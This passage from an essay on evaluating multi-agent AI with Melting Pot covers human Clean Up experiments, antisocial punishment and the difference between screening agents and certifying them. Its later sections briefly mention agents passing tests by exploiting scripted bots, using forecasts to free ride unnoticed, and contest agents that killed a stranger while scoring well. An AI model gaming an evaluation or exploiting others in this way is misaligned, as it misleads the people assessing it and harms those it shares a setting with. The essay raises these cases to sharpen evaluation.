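*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test directly whether agents rank the same with people as with artificial partners, and plans such a test with 100 participants and four types of agent. In another field, *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compares how five AI interviewers perform on three topics with simulated and with human interviewees. The two sets of results correlated strongly on 10 of 12 measures, with coefficients from 0.74 to 1. Researchers could make a similar comparison with the Melting Pot contest entries by letting people take the bots' places in a sample of scenarios, then checking whether the entries keep their ranking and whether the people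 object to any of them.

### Human groups in the orchard

People have already played a version of Clean Up, though without artificial newcomers. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, recruited 120 people and divided them into groups of five. Each group played 14 episodes of about two minutes. In half the episodes, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the rest, the other players all looked alike and people saw only their own bar. Players could also fine one another, which took 4 points from the punisher and 40 from the target.

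Groups cleaned more and earned more when players could identify one another, and they took turns cleaning instead of dividing the river into territories. Players had an incentive to free ride throughout. When everyone in a group cleaned a substantial amount, each player collected about 372 apples on average, but a lone free rider in an otherwise cooperative group collected about 466. When nobody cleaned much, players averaged 110.

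McKee and colleagues then trained artificial agents to play the same game. Purely selfish agents mostly fail to cooperate in Clean Up, so each agent also received an internal reward for its reputation,

$$r = -\alpha\,\max(\bar{c} - c,\,0) - \beta\,\max(c - \bar{c},\,0),$$

where $c$ is how much the agent has recently cleaned and $\bar{c}$ is the group's average. With $\alpha$ at about 2.7 and $\beta$ at about 0.18, an agent loses 15 times as much for cleaning less than average as for cleaning more than average by the same amount. In the anonymous condition, agents received information about other players' cleaning only when those players were nearby. Like the people, the agents cleaned more and took turns more when they could identify one another.

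Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) return to the same experiment in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues write that nobody had previously checked such models of Clean Up against human players.

The published test statistics give a rough estimate of how close the match is. For each measure, $F/(F + d)$ is the share of the variation between episodes that is associated with being identifiable, after allowing for differences between groups. Here $F$ is the test statistic and $d$ is its error degrees of freedom.

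| Measure | Artificial groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of cleaning | 78% | 39% |
| Group's total reward | 87% | 22% |
| Division into territories | 58% | 31% |
| Turn-taking | 71% | 9% |

The effects go in the same direction for people and agents on all four measures, but they are much more uniform among the agents. Being identifiable explains most of the variation in the agents' turn-taking but very little of the variation in people's. Part of this difference may come from the design. The same people played in both conditions, while the agents in each condition came from a separately trained population and had no experience of the other condition.

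Some of these matches are also more impressive than others. The agents' internal reward depends on knowing what others have cleaned, so it is unsurprising that they cleaned less when the researchers restricted that knowledge. Turn-taking is more impressive because the reward has no term for it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that agents learn it easily because apples become scarce soon after a cleaner leaves the river, which gives the others a clear signal. Agents that explore at random are much less likely to discover territories, since all five would have to stay in separate areas by chance.

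In the human version of the game, apples also stopped growing at a different point, when 60 per cent of the river was dirty rather than 32 per cent, and episodes had twice as many steps. McKee and colleagues made such changes because people and agents react at different speeds, and checked that both versions were still social dilemmas.

This experiment shows that artificial groups can resemble human ones in some respects. It doesn't show that an artificial newcomer could join a human group, because people and agents never played together. The agents also didn't have to find out that the group values cleaning, because their inputs already identify it as the behaviour that counts. Hughes and colleagues list this as a limitation. People got a similar hint from the bars on their screens.

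The human results raise a problem for the scenario in which two visitors free-ride on five reciprocators. The reciprocators respond only to how many players are cleaning, but in the human groups, whether players could see who was cleaning mattered a great deal. A high score in that scenario could therefore be a bad sign for how an agent would behave among people.

### What the bots' norms leave out

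In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains social norms by what people expect of each other. On her account, people follow a norm when they both expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Those others may be willing to punish people who don't. A commuter queues for a bus because she expects everyone else to queue and thinks they would disapprove if she pushed in. If people start pushing in, she may too, even though she still thinks queueing is right.

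A reciprocating bot checks how many others are cleaning, which is a crude substitute for the empirical expectation, but it has nothing that corresponds to the normative expectation. With people, an experimenter can change the two separately by telling some participants what most others did and the rest what most others approved of. In an office where everyone leaves early but believes the others disapprove of it, a newcomer who looks only at behaviour will misjudge what people expect.

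People also argue about what a rule means. Suppose a group of players agree that everyone must do a fair share of the cleaning. One cleans at the start of each episode and then eats for the rest, while another spends a long time at the river but keeps missing the dirt. The group may well disagree about which of them, if either, has broken the rule, and a newcomer can learn a lot from the argument. Scripted bots never argue about this, because the conditions in their program are either met or not.

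Gossip is missing too. People learn norms partly from what others say about someone who isn't there, and they may hear about a newcomer before meeting them. Leibo and colleagues say communication and language is the largest research area that their first set of games left out. In the human version of Clean Up, bars let everyone see who had cleaned, which is some of what gossip would have told them, but players couldn't use the bars to spread a false rumour or explain why someone had stopped.

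Human groups often leave punishment to an institution. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012), participants chose between punishing others themselves and paying for a third party to do it, as people pay for a police force. Most chose the third party, even though it cost money when nobody broke the rules, provided that cooperators who didn't pay for punishment faced punishment too. In Melting Pot, players have to punish others themselves by zapping them. A newcomer to a human society may go months without seeing anyone punished for breaking a rule and still get into serious trouble for breaking it.

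In other ways, institutions make a newcomer's task easier. They publish rules, put up signs and answer questions. Someone who moves to another country can read its highway code before driving there, and can ask a neighbour when to put the rubbish out. Melting Pot is a silent game, which makes it harder than real life in this respect, so an agent that can use language might score poorly there but still manage well among people who are willing to explain.

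### When people punish those who contribute

Sanctions are a less reliable guide to norms than the earlier examples suggest, because in some groups people punish those who contribute the most. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter documented this in 2008 by running the same experiment with 16 groups of participants around the world. *Conducting interactive experiments online* describes the design, in which the same four people play ten rounds of a game about contributing to a common pot, then ten more in which they can punish one another.

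In some places, participants punished almost only low contributors. In others, they punished high contributors just as much, and this "antisocial punishment" was sometimes strong enough to cancel the benefit punishment otherwise has for cooperation. It was more common in countries where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak.

It is easy to see why cooperation suffers. In the standard version of the game, as McKee and colleagues describe it, each player has 20 tokens and gets back 0.4 of every token it contributes, so contributing everything costs $20 \times 0.6 = 12$ tokens. Let $f_0$ be the average amount that a player loses to punishment after contributing nothing, and $f_{20}$ the average loss after contributing everything. Contributing then pays only if

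$$f_0 - f_{20} > 12.$$

If a group punishes both kinds of player equally, the left-hand side is zero however harsh the punishments are.

Antisocial punishment also makes the norm harder for a newcomer to infer. Suppose people in one town punish free riders in 30 per cent of rounds and contributors in 3 per cent. A newcomer who sees a punishment there can be fairly sure what it was for, because it is ten times as likely to follow free riding as contributing. In another town, people punish both equally often, in 20 per cent of rounds each, so a punishment doesn't show which of the two the group objects to. An agent that treats every punished act as forbidden could conclude after a few unlucky rounds that it shouldn't contribute. But people in the second town may still think everyone ought to contribute, and some of the punishment may be free riders' revenge for earlier fines.

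The effect of sanctions also depends on the game. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran experiments in Southern Europe, where antisocial punishment has traditionally been high. In the standard game, antisocial punishment damaged cooperation, as expected. In a second version, where the group's lowest contribution determined the outcome for everyone, participants punished each other significantly less, but the option to punish raised contributions substantially. An agent that learned what punishment means in one game could misread people from the same culture in the other.

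Researchers don't fully understand why societies differ. Antisocial punishment is usually more common where cooperation is low, but *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* points out that this is only a correlation, and that antisocial punishment could be the cause of low cooperation rather than the result. When the study varied the level of cooperation experimentally, high cooperation led to more antisocial punishment, the opposite of the pattern across societies.

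The human version of Clean Up provides only limited evidence about people in general. Its participants came from a pool run by the psychology department at University College London, and their average age was 21.5. Groups elsewhere might have used the fines quite differently.

Melting Pot's designers could include some of this variety. A puppeteer, the short program that sets a scripted bot's goals, could make the bot zap whichever player has cleaned the most. Seven-player groups with a few such bots would show whether a newcomer can distinguish punishment that enforces a group's rule from punishment that reflects only a few players' goals. To do so, the newcomer would need to track who punishes as well as who is punished.

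### What a simplified society can test

A model can be useful without closely resembling a society. Economists learn about markets from simulations with very simple traders, and Agapiou and colleagues see their approach as similar, with learning agents in place of the traders.

One defence of such models is that they can test explanations. Hughes and colleagues recommend collecting "stylized facts", regularities in human behaviour that any good model should reproduce. Their experiment provides two: people cooperate in Clean Up when they can identify one another, and anonymity destroys this cooperation. Several rival models can get agents to clean the river, for example by making them dislike inequality. But according to Hughes and colleagues, these models probably wouldn't predict an effect of anonymity, since they don't depend on agents identifying one another. The human data therefore give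 a reason to prefer the model based on reputation, even though its players are coloured squares. That model may still be wrong, because another could reproduce the same two facts.

Simplified societies can also expose failures. In the all-green berry field, the residents never switch from green, and the newcomer has already learned the map and the rules. If it keeps planting red there, there is little reason to expect it to do better among people who are less consistent. In a simulation, researchers can also make changes that would be impractical or unethical in a real community, such as removing every sanction at once.

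Bots don't need expectations or institutions to reveal failures this way. But testing whether an agent understands how people will respond requires people, and few studies test this directly. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, reviewed 113 works on models of other agents. Only nine had a main evaluation that measured a real person's response to an action chosen by the system or the experimenter, and only two of those compared the response with a forecast the system had made beforehand. Most of the other works measured something else, such as whether the system achieved its goal. None of the 25 works on language models included an experiment that met all these conditions.

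Jiang and Wang propose an experiment on negotiation that researchers could adapt to norms. Before acting, a newcomer would estimate how likely the residents are to object if it eats without cleaning, and how likely they are to object if it cleans first. The experimenter would then choose one of the two actions at random and record what the residents do. The error of each forecast is

$$(\hat{p} - Y)^2,$$

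where $\hat{p}$ is the predicted probability of an objection, and $Y$ is 1 if somebody objects and 0 if nobody does. A newcomer that predicts an objection with probability 0.8 has an error of 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. To show that it has learned about this group in particular, its average error should be lower than that of a forecaster that knows only how often people in general object to each action.

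Random choice matters because newcomers don't choose their actions at random. If they tend to skip cleaning only among easygoing people, records of their behaviour will make skipping look safer than it is.

Even good forecasts wouldn't show that an agent behaves well. Jiang and Wang mention a study of a tutoring system in which a model's predictions about new learners improved, but the teaching policy chosen with its help earned less reward. An agent could likewise predict objections accurately and use those predictions to free ride when no one is likely to object.

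### Screening agents and certifying them

Whether Melting Pot can predict anything about human societies depends on whether its results are used to rule agents out or to approve them. Similarly, failing an eyesight test is a good reason not to let someone drive, but nobody would give out a driving licence just for passing one.

In an invented example, 10 of 100 candidate agents can adapt to the norms of a human group. Nine of those 10 pass a test with bots, but so do 36 of the other 90, either by being cautious out of habit or by exploiting the bots. So only 9 of the 45 agents that pass (20 per cent) can adapt to a human group's norms, compared with one of the 55 that fail. A test with these results would be useful for rejecting agents but of little use for approving them.

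A screen of this kind works only if capable agents usually pass. If only five of the ten capable agents pass, about 8 per cent of the agents that fail are capable, compared with 10 per cent of all candidates, so failing is very weak evidence that an agent is incapable. Capable agents could easily fail this often if researchers rely on focal per-capita return. In the Clean Up scenario with four altruists, a visitor that does its share of the cleaning earns less than one that only eats. A screen based on reward would reject the visitor that cleans, even though many people would prefer it as a neighbour.

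Melting Pot is therefore a better screen when researchers choose scenarios in which considerate behaviour is also rewarded, and examine what an agent did as well as what it earned. The two focal players who killed a stranger in the 2023 contest would pass a screen based on reward alone, but a developer who watched the recording would have good reason not to put them among people. Researchers can also check the bots' own reward, which Agapiou and colleagues see as a possible indicator of how an agent would affect humans. A large loss for the bots is worth investigating, but a small one is weak reassurance, because people mind being cheated, ignored or obstructed even when the game takes no reward away.

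A certificate would need evidence from people at each stage. The agent would have to play with human partners, then join human groups with established norms it doesn't know in advance. NormGym's trial with people doesn't provide this evidence, because the people were the newcomers and the residents were programs. The groups would have to come from more than one society, including some where people punish contributors. Residents would need to say whether they approve of what the newcomer did, and the trials would have to last long enough for gossip and disputes to arise.

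Such a certificate would still apply only to places and customs similar to those in the trials. Drivers in one city may honk only to warn of danger, while drivers in another honk at anyone slow to start at a green light. A self-driving car that fits in in the first city could treat every honk in the second as a warning of danger. Its manufacturer would need to run new trials there, and perhaps again in the first city once its own cars made up most of the traffic.
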